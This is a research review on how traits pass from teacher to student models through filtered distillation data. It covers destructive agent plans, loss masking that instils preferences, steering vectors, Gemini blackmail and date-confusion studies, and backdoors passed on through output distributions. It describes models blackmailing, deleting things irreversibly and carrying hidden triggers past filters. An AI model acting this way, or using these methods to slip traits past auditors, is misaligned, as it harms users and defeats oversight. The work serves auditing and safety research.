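Some of the gap remained, and rewording the answers didn't remove it either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's paraphrased answers was still the more cautious.

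Some of this may be fairly ordinary imitation. An attitude can show in written reasoning, and a very attentive reader might learn to recognise which teacher wrote an answer. But that wouldn't help an overseer who had one file of correct answers and no reason to suspect it.

### Plans written by agents

Developers also distil agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The training text consists of trajectories, or records of what the teacher planned and did. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless jobs such as logging test results. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

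The student then faced ambiguous tasks, in which it could reasonably delete something or take a milder step, such as archiving it. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the instructions forbade deletion, students nearly always obeyed, and the student's scores on general tests were close to the original's. A developer would have had to test ambiguous cases to notice the problem.

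Part of that increase comes from the form of the teacher's plans rather than its preference for deletion. The plans were short and went straight to a single action, and training on such plans makes a student commit sooner. To measure this effect, Dang's team trained a control teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each destructive one. The control teacher's student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

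They also built a simulated environment in which agents could investigate before acting and their actions had consequences. There, the biased teacher's student ended 33.9% of its episodes with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

Results varied widely from run to run. The 35.5% average came from three students that scored 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. With a Qwen model as the student, the rate rose by 9.3 points on average but fell in one of the three runs. A clean test of one student is therefore weak evidence that the data is safe.

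A typical surviving plan, "Use the generate_report() tool to record the load test results," contains nothing objectionable. Dang's team told another AI model to flag any plan that even hinted at deletion, including doubtful cases. This removed one plan out of 1,200, and students trained without that plan were no less destructive on average.

Someone who examined the file as a whole could have noticed that the biased teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, while the original model's averaged about 65. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two apart every time. However, the clipped style doesn't account for the trait, because the control teachers wrote the same way and their students started with a destructive action in the simulated environment only slightly more often than the original model did.

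The filter also removed every plan the teacher wrote for some prompts. In the three runs, the surviving plans covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts, while plans from the control teachers covered all 60. Dang's team suggest that the pattern of missing prompts could carry the trait, in which case an inspector could approve every remaining line and still miss it. The missing prompts can't fully explain the transfer, because the trait also passed between larger models for which the filter removed little. But an overseer who wants to check whether they contribute needs the list of prompts and the discarded plans as well as the final file.

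### Random numbers with no teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They paired 19,990 prompts asking for more numbers with replies made of numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. After training on the whole dataset, Llama-3.2-1B still named the elephant as its favourite animal about 17% of the time.

They then estimated, for each number in each reply, whether training on it would make the model more or less likely to answer "elephant". They trained new students on the same file but excluded some of the numbers from the loss. These numbers stayed in the students' input, but the students weren't trained to predict them.

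When Long and Paulo left out the 27% of numbers that counted most against elephants, the student named the elephant 80% of the time. Leaving out only 10% was enough to reach 50%. Leaving out the 27% that counted most in favour of elephants brought the rate down to about zero, and leaving out a random 27% changed almost nothing. They tried 17 animals in all. The rate rose from 2% to 54% for cats and from 4% to 45% for wolves, but barely changed for polar bears.

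When the researchers ranked the numbers by their estimated influence and left out one tenth of them at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from one end of the ranking to the other, so no small set of numbers was responsible. The estimates had to come from a student that had already trained on the file. With estimates from the original model, the same procedure raised the rate only to between 25% and 28%.

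Long and Paulo call this a preliminary note and say they are unsure why it works. It worked best in models that store a number such as 713 as a single token. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds, so an auditor can't draw up a general list of suspicious numbers to search for.

The training text in this experiment came from a random number generator, so neither reading it nor tracing its source would have revealed the trait. In the earlier experiments, the teacher had left some trace in the text, which an auditor with a good comparison file might have found by counting. Here, the student that nearly always chose the elephant and the student that never did had the same training text, so no analysis of that text could have told them apart.

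The two students differed only in which numbers counted in the loss. Developers routinely use a mask to leave parts of a text, usually the prompts, out of the loss, so a mask would not look odd. Someone who controlled it could in principle use it to change a model on purpose. Storing the mask takes only one bit per token, so an overseer could reasonably ask for it along with the text.

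## Why unrelated text moves a student toward its teacher

In the experiment with random numbers, Long and Paulo changed only which numbers counted in the loss, and this changed the student's favourite animal. A neural network computes all its outputs from the same parameters, so training it to write numbers also affects what it writes about animals. The direction of the change is harder to explain, because shared parameters alone would also allow a student trained on numbers from a teacher that prefers owls to drift towards frogs, or away from owls.

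Cloud's team offered an explanation in their original study, with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one sufficiently small training step on any task. If the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs, that step can't move its parameters away from the teacher's. Madl (2026) restates the result in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*: the student's step either goes towards the teacher or is at right angles to that direction.

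### One small step

An invented model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, shows why. The model's score for "owl" is $2a + b$ and its score for the number 713 is $a - b$. (Real models are far more complicated, but their scores also change roughly linearly over a small enough step.) Training the teacher to raise its owl score increases $a$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.1. As a side effect, its score for 713 rises by 0.1.

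The student trains only to match that number score. Its step raises $a$ by 0.05 and lowers $b$ by 0.05, so its owl score rises by 0.05 even though it wasn't trained on owls. The step moves $b$ the wrong way but still goes in the teacher's direction overall.

If the number score were $a - 3b$ instead, the teacher's training would lower it by 0.1. The student would learn to lower it too, by moving $a$ down 0.01 and $b$ up 0.03, and its owl score would still rise, by 0.01. The link between the two scores applies once in the teacher and once in the student, so even a negative link raises the student's owl score. This no longer holds when the models differ. If a student of the second kind learns from a teacher of the first kind, it raises its score for 713 and its owl score falls by 0.01.

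In general, let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small vector $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the outputs on some input. The teacher's outputs have then moved by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its parameters move by $\delta$:

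$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the student's step goes in the teacher's direction. It is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's training didn't change its outputs on that input. The argument also works when the student matches output distributions, but with sampled text it holds only on average.

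A student's parameters can move closer to the teacher's without making the student behave more like the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that when both models take a single step, the student's outputs on the teacher's task either move in a direction that reduces the teacher's original training loss or don't move at all.

The theorem doesn't cover the many training steps that real teachers and students take. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets it as applying near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves away from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but a long series of student steps may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change. The theorem also doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass to the student.

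### Digits learned from noise

Cloud's team also ran a small image-classification experiment in which the student learns to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any in training. Chauhan and Shah (2026) examined a version of this experiment in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* to find where the transfer happens.

The network takes in the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two hidden layers of 512 units each and produces 13 logits. Ten of these represent the digits 0 to 9, and the other three, the auxiliary logits, have no meaning. The teacher was trained on labelled digits using only the ten digit logits. The student started with the same random parameters but was trained only on images of pure noise, to match the softmax probabilities of the teacher's three auxiliary logits. The student's training objective never included its digit logits, yet they classified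 54.3% of real digits correctly, against 10% for guessing.

Training the teacher did not change the part of its output layer that produces the auxiliary logits, so those logits changed only because the layers below them had changed. To match them, the student had to adjust its own lower layers in a similar way. Its untrained digit logits could then recognize digits because they still used nearly the same output layer as the teacher's.

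Chauhan and Shah tested this explanation by freezing one layer of the student at a time. Freezing the first layer cut accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer left it at 38.2%, a drop within the noise. But giving the student a freshly randomised output layer reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. The student evidently needs to start with the teacher's output layer but doesn't need to train it. (The starting accuracies differ because the experiments used different random seeds, so the 54.3% is also only a rough figure.)

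They then raised the teacher's learning rate, so that its parameters ended up further from the starting point:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The last teacher recognised digits as well as the second, but its student did no better than chance. The teacher's auxiliary logits still contained about 1.79 bits of information about the input digit, compared with 1.84 bits for the second teacher. The student could not use that information because the teacher had moved too far from their shared starting point.

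In another experiment, Chauhan and Shah moved the teacher's starting parameters away from the student's in stages and compared the two models' hidden states using CKA. This similarity score is 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same geometry, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Across 16 settings, similarity and student accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. But a single similarity threshold wouldn't work as a test for transfer, even in this small network. Accuracy had fallen only about halfway at a similarity of 0.85 in this experiment, but it was already at chance at 0.89 in the learning-rate experiment.

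This student was trained on logits rather than text. It had to match three of them on each of 300,000 noise images, and with about 256 auxiliary logits its accuracy rose to 92.6%. A language model has far more logits than that, but a student trained on sampled text gets only one token at each position. The digit experiments are therefore better evidence about training on output distributions than about training on lists of numbers.

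### Particular numbers and particular positions

*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposes that language models link some numbers to some animals. It calls this token entanglement and attributes it to the softmax bottleneck. Because the model computes every logit from the same hidden state, which has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, raising the logit of "owl" also slightly raises those of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that favors "owl" would therefore write "087" slightly more often than usual. Training a student to do the same would also raise its probability of writing "owl".

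Zur and colleagues tested the link without training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. The entangled numbers were also more common in files written by teachers that favoured the matching animal, and for most animals, counting them was enough to identify the teacher's favourite.

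If this were the whole explanation, removing the rare tokens should stop the transfer. When Zur's team prevented a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. A later experiment by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, presented at ICLR 2026, is harder to reconcile with entanglement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* recounts that they trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled with the animal, and the students still acquired the trait.

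Chauhan and Shah also found that a "you love this number" prompt raised the probability of 18 out of 20 animals in a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions, but of only one in the base model. The base model may have ignored the instruction, but the two models' output matrices were nearly identical, so the geometry of the output matrix isn't enough to produce the effect.

Entanglement probably matters in some kinds of distillation. When Madl excluded a company's name from the loss, so that the student was never trained on it directly, the student's probability for the name still rose to 40% on average. Changing the output matrix to separate the name from similar tokens nearly eliminated the effect, while random changes of the same size did not. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* reviews these and other results and concludes that a single explanation based on the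 vocabulary is unlikely to cover every case.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) lists alternative explanations, including one from Schrodi's team that looks at positions in the text rather than particular numbers. The team had teachers with different favourite animals answer the same prompts, always choosing the most probable token. Their outputs were nearly identical, and the few tokens where they differed are called divergence tokens. Training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out of the loss largely suppressed it. The 2% of positions that Tang and Yen left out of their science answers were of the same kind.

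Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently on three models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* Divergence tokens made up about 10% of their data and were the best overall predictor of which tokens carried the preference. Another method used gradients to estimate each token's influence. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the top 10% of tokens by that estimate had as much effect as training on the whole file, even though those tokens included only 20% of the divergence tokens. Divergence tokens generally accounted for most of the gradient method's success, but in OLMo the method found a different signal.

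The signal also becomes harder to remove as the file grows. An experiment in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) excluded from the loss the first token in each example where the teacher and the untrained student disagreed. With 10,000 examples, 55% of the effect remained, and with 60,000, 84% remained. The experiment excluded only one token per example, so it doesn't contradict Schrodi's result, but it shows that much of the trait can pass through the rest of the text.

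### Many small pushes in one direction

A second group of explanations treats a trait as a direction and training as the sum of many small pushes along it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an approximation called log-linearity:

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

Here $s$ is a system prompt, $p$ is a user's prompt and $r$ is a reply. The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the model's behaviour under the system prompt, and $\psi(p,r)$ represents the pair of prompt and reply. Both vectors have roughly 10,000 entries. The difference between $\phi$ with the owl prompt and $\phi$ without it represents the model's love of owls. Training on a reply moves the student in that direction if the owl prompt makes the reply more likely, whatever the reply is about.

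The effect of one reply can be tiny. If the owl prompt makes each of 10,000 replies 1% more likely, it makes the whole file about 10⁴³ times more likely. Inspecting single examples can therefore be misleading, as Syla and Li (2026) point out in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes that share the paper's title.

Log-linearity implies that the text doesn't need to come from a teacher with the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply, and selected the pairs most favoured under a system prompt requiring Spanish. The data contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The method also worked across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a replication in which selected pairs strengthened the chosen trait more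 than random pairs did.

This fits Long and Paulo's result that choosing among random numbers was enough to produce a preference. But the most effective numbers differed between models, whereas the simplest form of log-linearity assumes that different models share the same $\psi$. That assumption may hold better for meaningful text than for numbers.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed the pushes through training. For each reply, they computed a preference gap, the reply's log probability under the trait's system prompt minus its average log probability under several neutral prompts. A single reply's gap can be negative, but the expected gap for replies written by the teacher can't be, because it equals an average of KL divergences.

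At the start of training, a reply's gap correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). When Liu and colleagues sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that increase comes from averaging over hundreds of replies, which removes noise, so the comparison doesn't show that each reply's effect grows during training.

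The gaps also predicted behaviour, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu's team divided number lists from a malicious teacher into six groups by gap size. Students trained on the two groups with the largest gaps gave malicious answers 36% and 41% of the time, while the student trained on the group with the smallest gaps never did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups differed little.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, locates the direction inside the model.

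A steering vector is a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. In one experiment, the steering vector was the average of a model's hidden states when it was told to love cats, minus their average under a neutral prompt. When a student was trained on numbers generated by the model told to love cats, the student's own hidden states shifted in much the same direction as this vector.

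Blank's team then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student, even though the teacher still had the prompt about cats. The preference did pass when they dropped the prompt and added only the vector. Undoing the trained student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of its preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also found that a steered teacher writes numbers that carry its trait.

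This account explains why some animals don't transfer. In tests of 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B, Blank's team found that the better a vector worked when added to the original model, the better that animal transferred through training (a rank correlation of 0.75). Neither steering nor training had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Students even learned random vectors from steered teachers, but those vectors had no recognisable trait.

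The steering vector account also explains why a shared base model helps. A steering vector affects number-writing differently in each model, so a different model can't easily recover the vector from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

A single step of plain gradient descent was enough to pass some of the teacher's ability to the digit classifier. In Blank's experiments with language models, plain gradient descent failed, and the trait passed only with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each parameter. Without that rescaling, a few parameters with very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent push along the vector. Training all of the model's parameters also failed, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones, succeeded. Other researchers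 have reported success with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, though Blank's team couldn't reproduce it. The theorem shows that the push exists, but whether it still has an effect after thousands of noisy updates evidently depends on the training method.

### Where an overseer would have to look

These explanations overlap. Divergence tokens are places where the pushes are unusually strong, and a steering vector is one form that the accumulated change can take. For an overseer, they differ mainly in where the evidence should be:

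| Explanation | Where the signal should be | What an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token entanglement | Certain numbers that appear too often in the file | The model's output scores and files from other teachers |
| Divergence tokens | A small share of positions in the text | Teachers with other traits, run on the same text |
| Log-linearity and drift | The total over the whole file | A guess at the trait and a model to score each reply |
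| Steering vectors | The student's hidden states after training | The weights of the student and its base model |

Entanglement gives an auditor who has only the text the best chance of detecting distillation, because the evidence would be how often certain tokens appear. But the auditor couldn't tell that the number 087 is linked to owls until someone had queried the model.

The preference gap is also concentrated in a few tokens. Liu and colleagues examined more than 7,000 number lists from each of two Qwen teachers, one malicious and one fond of owls. In lists of roughly 40 tokens, the five tokens with the largest gaps, positive or negative, made up on average 71% of the total for the malicious teacher and 67% for the owl teacher. Some concentration is expected because any teacher will put a comma after a number, and only the digits leave much room for a preference.

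Finding those five tokens requires comparing a model's probabilities for the same text under the trait's prompt and under neutral prompts, so the overseer must already suspect the trait. Knowing what the teacher was told to love isn't enough, because students can pick up a different preference from its text. In one experiment, Liu's team took number lists written by a Qwen teacher told to love cats and sorted them by their preference gap for owls. Students trained on the top two of six groups named owls about 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the other four.

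## Filtering a teacher's text: the Gemini experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose, but Google's Gemini models have unwanted traits that arose unintentionally. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study of why deleting the training examples that show such a trait often fails to remove it.

The examples come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with finished answers. If another model wrote the answers, this is distillation on sampled text. The team had already found, in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, that two Gemini models given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the production versions on a range of safety tests. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future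 versions of Gemini.

The filtering study measured three traits, using another AI model to score the responses. For date confusion, Gemini summarised documents dated 2026, and the score was the share of responses in which it doubted that the year was 2026. For blackmail, Gemini handled a company's email in a contrived scenario and found evidence of an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage. For negative emotion, a user repeatedly told Gemini that its answers were wrong, and the score was the average intensity of the emotion it expressed, from 0 to 10.

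### One set of prompts, several teachers

The student in all the main runs was the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind drew 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, and used the same prompts with four different sets of answers. One set was the original answers in Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had generated. The other three sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

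The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed date confusion and blackmail, but the student trained on Olmo's answers showed neither. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to behave like their teachers. The prompts and the base model were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the answers.

A weak model can pass the blackmail test by failing to notice the opportunity, and Olmo 3 itself almost never noticed it. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed it slightly less often than the other students, but that doesn't explain its low blackmail rate, because it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

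The team then looked for the answers responsible. An AI judge picked out 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved roleplay. The team trained new students on mixtures of the two sets of answers, testing date confusion with the date prompts and blackmail with the roleplay prompts. Both traits followed the same pattern:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
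|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | Absent |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present, almost unchanged |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers to about 5% or 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect on it. A person reading the 9,266 examples left after the date deletion would have found hardly any mention of a date, yet the student trained on them still gave answers that expressed doubt about the year.

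Google DeepMind calls these sets of prompts both sufficient and necessary for the traits. They are sufficient, but the deletion runs show that Gemini's answers to them weren't strictly necessary. Removing a trait required training the student on another source's answers to those prompts.

### Why deletion and replacement differ

An invented model with two numbers reproduces the whole table. In this model, the student's tendency to doubt the date is $g + d$, where $g$ is a general habit that affects every answer and $d$ affects only answers about dates. Both start at zero. On ordinary prompts, Gemini's answers train $g$ to 1 and Olmo's train it to 0. On date prompts, Gemini's answers train the sum $g + d$ to 1 and Olmo's train it to 0.

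If Gemini answers every prompt, $g$ becomes 1 and $d$ stays at 0, so the student's answers express doubt about the date. Deleting the date prompts doesn't change this, because $g$ is still 1 and no example moves $d$ away from 0. If Olmo's answers replace Gemini's on the date prompts, $d$ has to fall to −1 to cancel the general habit, and the doubt disappears. If Gemini answers only the date prompts, $g$ is 0 and $d$ rises to 1, so the doubt returns.

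Deleting examples leaves the student with no instruction about dates, so it extends whatever it learned elsewhere, whereas replacing them trains it directly to do something different. The team found another sign of this when it randomly chose Gemini's or Olmo's answer for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, as it would in the invented model. Blackmail fits less well, since a smaller share of Gemini's answers seemed to be enough to produce it and the results were noisier.

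The invented model doesn't explain what the general habit is, or why answers that don't mention dates would teach it.

### Negative emotion

The third trait, negative emotion, behaved differently. It fell when Google DeepMind trained Gemini on Olmo's prompts instead of Google's own, but which model answered the prompts made little difference. Deleting examples of negative emotion from Google's own training mixture had not eliminated it either.

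One possible reason is that Olmo's prompts rarely show a user rejecting one answer after another. Any teacher would then have few chances to demonstrate a calm response, and the student would fall back on what it learned in pretraining. The pretrained models do seem to differ, since Olmo's base model expressed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same Olmo data. Google's own prompts might also draw frustrated answers from the teacher. The team did not test which of these explanations was correct.

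The emotion test comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which compares Google's open Gemma models with models from other companies. After eight rounds on an impossible number puzzle, the largest Gemma model expressed strong negative emotion in more than 70% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for models from outside Google. Soligo and colleagues traced the difference mainly to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. When they had models continue a response that began neutrally, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration 6% of the time and its base model 2%, while the post-trained Qwen and Olmo models never did.

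That suggests a smaller role for the base model than the Gemini result does, but the models and tests were different. Soligo and colleagues also found a remedy that resembles replacement. They paired each of 280 frustrated Gemma responses with a calm response to the same puzzle and trained the model to prefer the calm one. The share of responses with strong negative emotion fell from 35% to 0.3%.

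### The same test on open models

An independent researcher has since repeated parts of the Gemini study with open-weight models. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo's mixture, and each student came from a different model family than its teacher.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma-4-31B, which blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario where its goal conflicted with the company's. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which had already been trained to chat.

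| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original Nemotron) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The contrast between deletion and replacement held up, although replacement didn't quite return the student to its original rate. The transfer depended on which model was the student. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed at most 1% of the time after the researcher trained it on Gemma's answers.

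Unlike in the Gemini study, negative emotion passed from the teacher, Gemma-3-27B, to the student, Qwen's base model. An AI judge removed every example in which it found even a trace of negative emotion, 1,011 in total, but the student still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Pooling the judge's verdicts from several passes removed almost twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63. Both students scored higher than one trained on answers from a Llama model. The effects are small and come largely from mild expressions that scored 1 or 2, so they show that some negative emotion was transmitted despite the filter, not that the students became as distressed as Gemma.

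The last trait was political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics such as the Tiananmen massacre. A classifier found only four answers on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000 that Qwen wrote for Olmo's prompts. After the researcher removed those four, a small Llama student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1% before training.

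There was almost nothing to delete in this case, so the researcher added 660 prompts about China. The student's denials fell to about 5% when Gemma-3-27B, a more honest teacher on these topics, answered the prompts, and rose to 48% when Qwen answered them.

### What the remaining answers might carry

Google DeepMind began with seven hypotheses. Swapping teachers ruled out some of them for date confusion and blackmail. These traits depended on which teacher wrote the answers, so pretraining had not fixed them and Olmo's prompts alone had not produced them.

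The simplest remaining explanation is that filters miss mild examples. A judge looking for doubts about the year might pass an answer that is merely too suspicious of its prompt, and the student could extend that suspicion to dates. One experiment in the study was a fairly good test of this idea. In 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned that the model might be in a simulation, which seems closely related to doubting the date. Swapping or deleting those examples affected date confusion no more than the team expected from changing that much data.

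For blackmail, the related habit appears to be roleplay. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a part, so a student that learns to roleplay also learns to blackmail. But almost every subset the team tried had some effect on blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which one of the models had refused, was enough to increase blackmail. None of these answers contained anything a blackmail filter is meant to flag.

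*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a broader explanation. It argues that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a training example's effect on the student depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

Their evidence includes models that become broadly harmful after being trained to write insecure code. The same training doesn't have this effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request isn't a sign of bad character. In the Gemini study, training on thousands of answers in Gemini's style might lead the student to infer a character who would also doubt the date, even if none of the answers mentioned a date.

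The student may have read about Gemini's habits during pretraining and adopted this character after learning from the answers that it is Gemini. The open-model study tested the equivalent explanation for negative emotion by removing every answer that named Google, Gemma or related products. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as negative.

The student could also infer the character from the answers alone. A separate project on Olmo 3 offers some support for this. It found that training on coding problems alone still brought out many of the assistant's general habits. For most of those habits, deleting the examples that seemed most responsible reduced the habit no more than deleting examples at random.

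The simplest form of the persona explanation, though, doesn't easily explain what happened when the team replaced the 734 answers. Gemini had still written nearly 93% of the file, so if the student had inferred a single overall character from all of it, the doubt about dates should have survived. The student must have learned something narrower as well, about how this character deals with dates. Google DeepMind also considers a single "Gemini-ness" unlikely, because the three traits responded so differently to the same changes.

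Underspecification partly explains what happens after a deletion, since the student then has no examples to follow on the deleted topic. But it can't fully explain date confusion. If the student simply fell back on its pretraining, it would have treated the date the same way whoever wrote the other answers. Instead, it doubted the date when Gemini wrote them but not when Olmo did.

### Is it subliminal learning?

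Google DeepMind counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initialisations. That inference was reasonable because Anthropic reported in the original owl experiments that transfer failed between different base models.

Different initialisations make subliminal learning less likely to be the main cause, but they don't rule it out. Tang and colleagues have found some transfer between different initialisations, and Tang and Yen have found larger shifts across model families. Two Gemini models may also share pretraining data and other ingredients that help a trait pass between them.

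The team also argues that the students didn't simply copy their teachers, because they scored lower than their teachers on date confusion and higher on blackmail. The lower score is consistent with subliminal learning, which usually passes on only part of a trait. But the higher blackmail scores fit better with the idea that the students learned a related habit, such as roleplay, and took it further.

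Different parts of the data may well transmit the trait in different ways. Gemini's answers about dates are plainly related to date confusion, so the transfer through those 734 prompts isn't subliminal by the usual definition. The transfer that remains after those prompts are deleted could be subliminal if the remaining answers are unrelated in meaning to the trait, but nobody has shown that they are. The team still can't identify which examples, or which features of them, carry a trait through a filter.

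### Substitution as a test

An overseer with the full text record can still run the same kind of test without settling this question. They need the prompts, the teacher's answers, the student's base model, a second teacher without the trait and a way to measure the trait. They replace some of the answers with the second teacher's, train a new student and see whether the trait changes. This is cheap with small models. For the student that picked up Gemma's negative emotion, generating the answers cost about $3 and training cost about $30. With a model the size of Gemini, testing each guess requires a much more expensive run.

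The test also depends on the overseer making good guesses about which trait to measure and which prompts to change. Google DeepMind mostly chose its subsets by guessing what might matter. Reading the file can suggest candidates, as it did with the date prompts, but roleplay is a less obvious place to look for the cause of blackmail.

A replacement teacher also passes on its own traits. When Tang and Yen replaced the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's, the students avoided harm more often and did about as well on held-out questions. But in their rewording experiment, the effect of the unmodified teacher's answers depended heavily on which model reworded them. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell 14.5 points from its level before training when Ministral-8B reworded the answers, and rose 18.6 points when Granite did.

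## Output distributions compared with sampled text

The students in the Gemini study learned only from text, without seeing the teacher's probabilities. In the owl example, sampled text gave the same push on average as the whole table, but with added noise. If two students read the same text and only one of them sees the probabilities, most of the difference between them should come from that noise. An overseer would want to know how well the noise protects against unwanted traits.

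### A backdoor and two exams

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, kept the text the same and changed only the training signal. Some teacher models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These teachers answered ordinary prompts normally but refused at least 98.5% of prompts that contained the trigger. Other teachers were trained on questions from a science exam.

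Each teacher wrote two files of 3,000 examples. One contained number lists like those in the owl experiment, and the other answers to questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Neither file included an example of the backdoor or an exam question. The researchers trained one student on the tokens in each file and another on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at the same positions. They repeated this with four student models from the Qwen and Gemma families and with four triggers. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that the students refused.

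| Training | Number lists | Dolly answers | Both files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | – | 2.19% |
| Sampled text | 2.12% | 1.31% | 1.72% |
| Output distributions | 9.91% | 31.03% | 20.47% |

Training on output distributions passed on much of the backdoor, while training on sampled text passed on none of it. The larger Gemma student had the highest refusal rate on triggered prompts. After matching distributions on the Dolly answers, it refused 85.5% of triggered prompts and about 4% of ordinary ones. After training on the same answers as sampled text, it refused 1.5% of triggered prompts, the same rate as before training. The results varied widely with the trigger and the student. For the other three triggers, the same Gemma student refused between 41.5% and 46% of triggered prompts, and the smallest Qwen student never refused more than 19%.

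Each combination had only one training run, so the individual figures are uncertain. But on the Dolly answers, training on output distributions produced more refusals than training on sampled text in all 16 combinations of student and trigger, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

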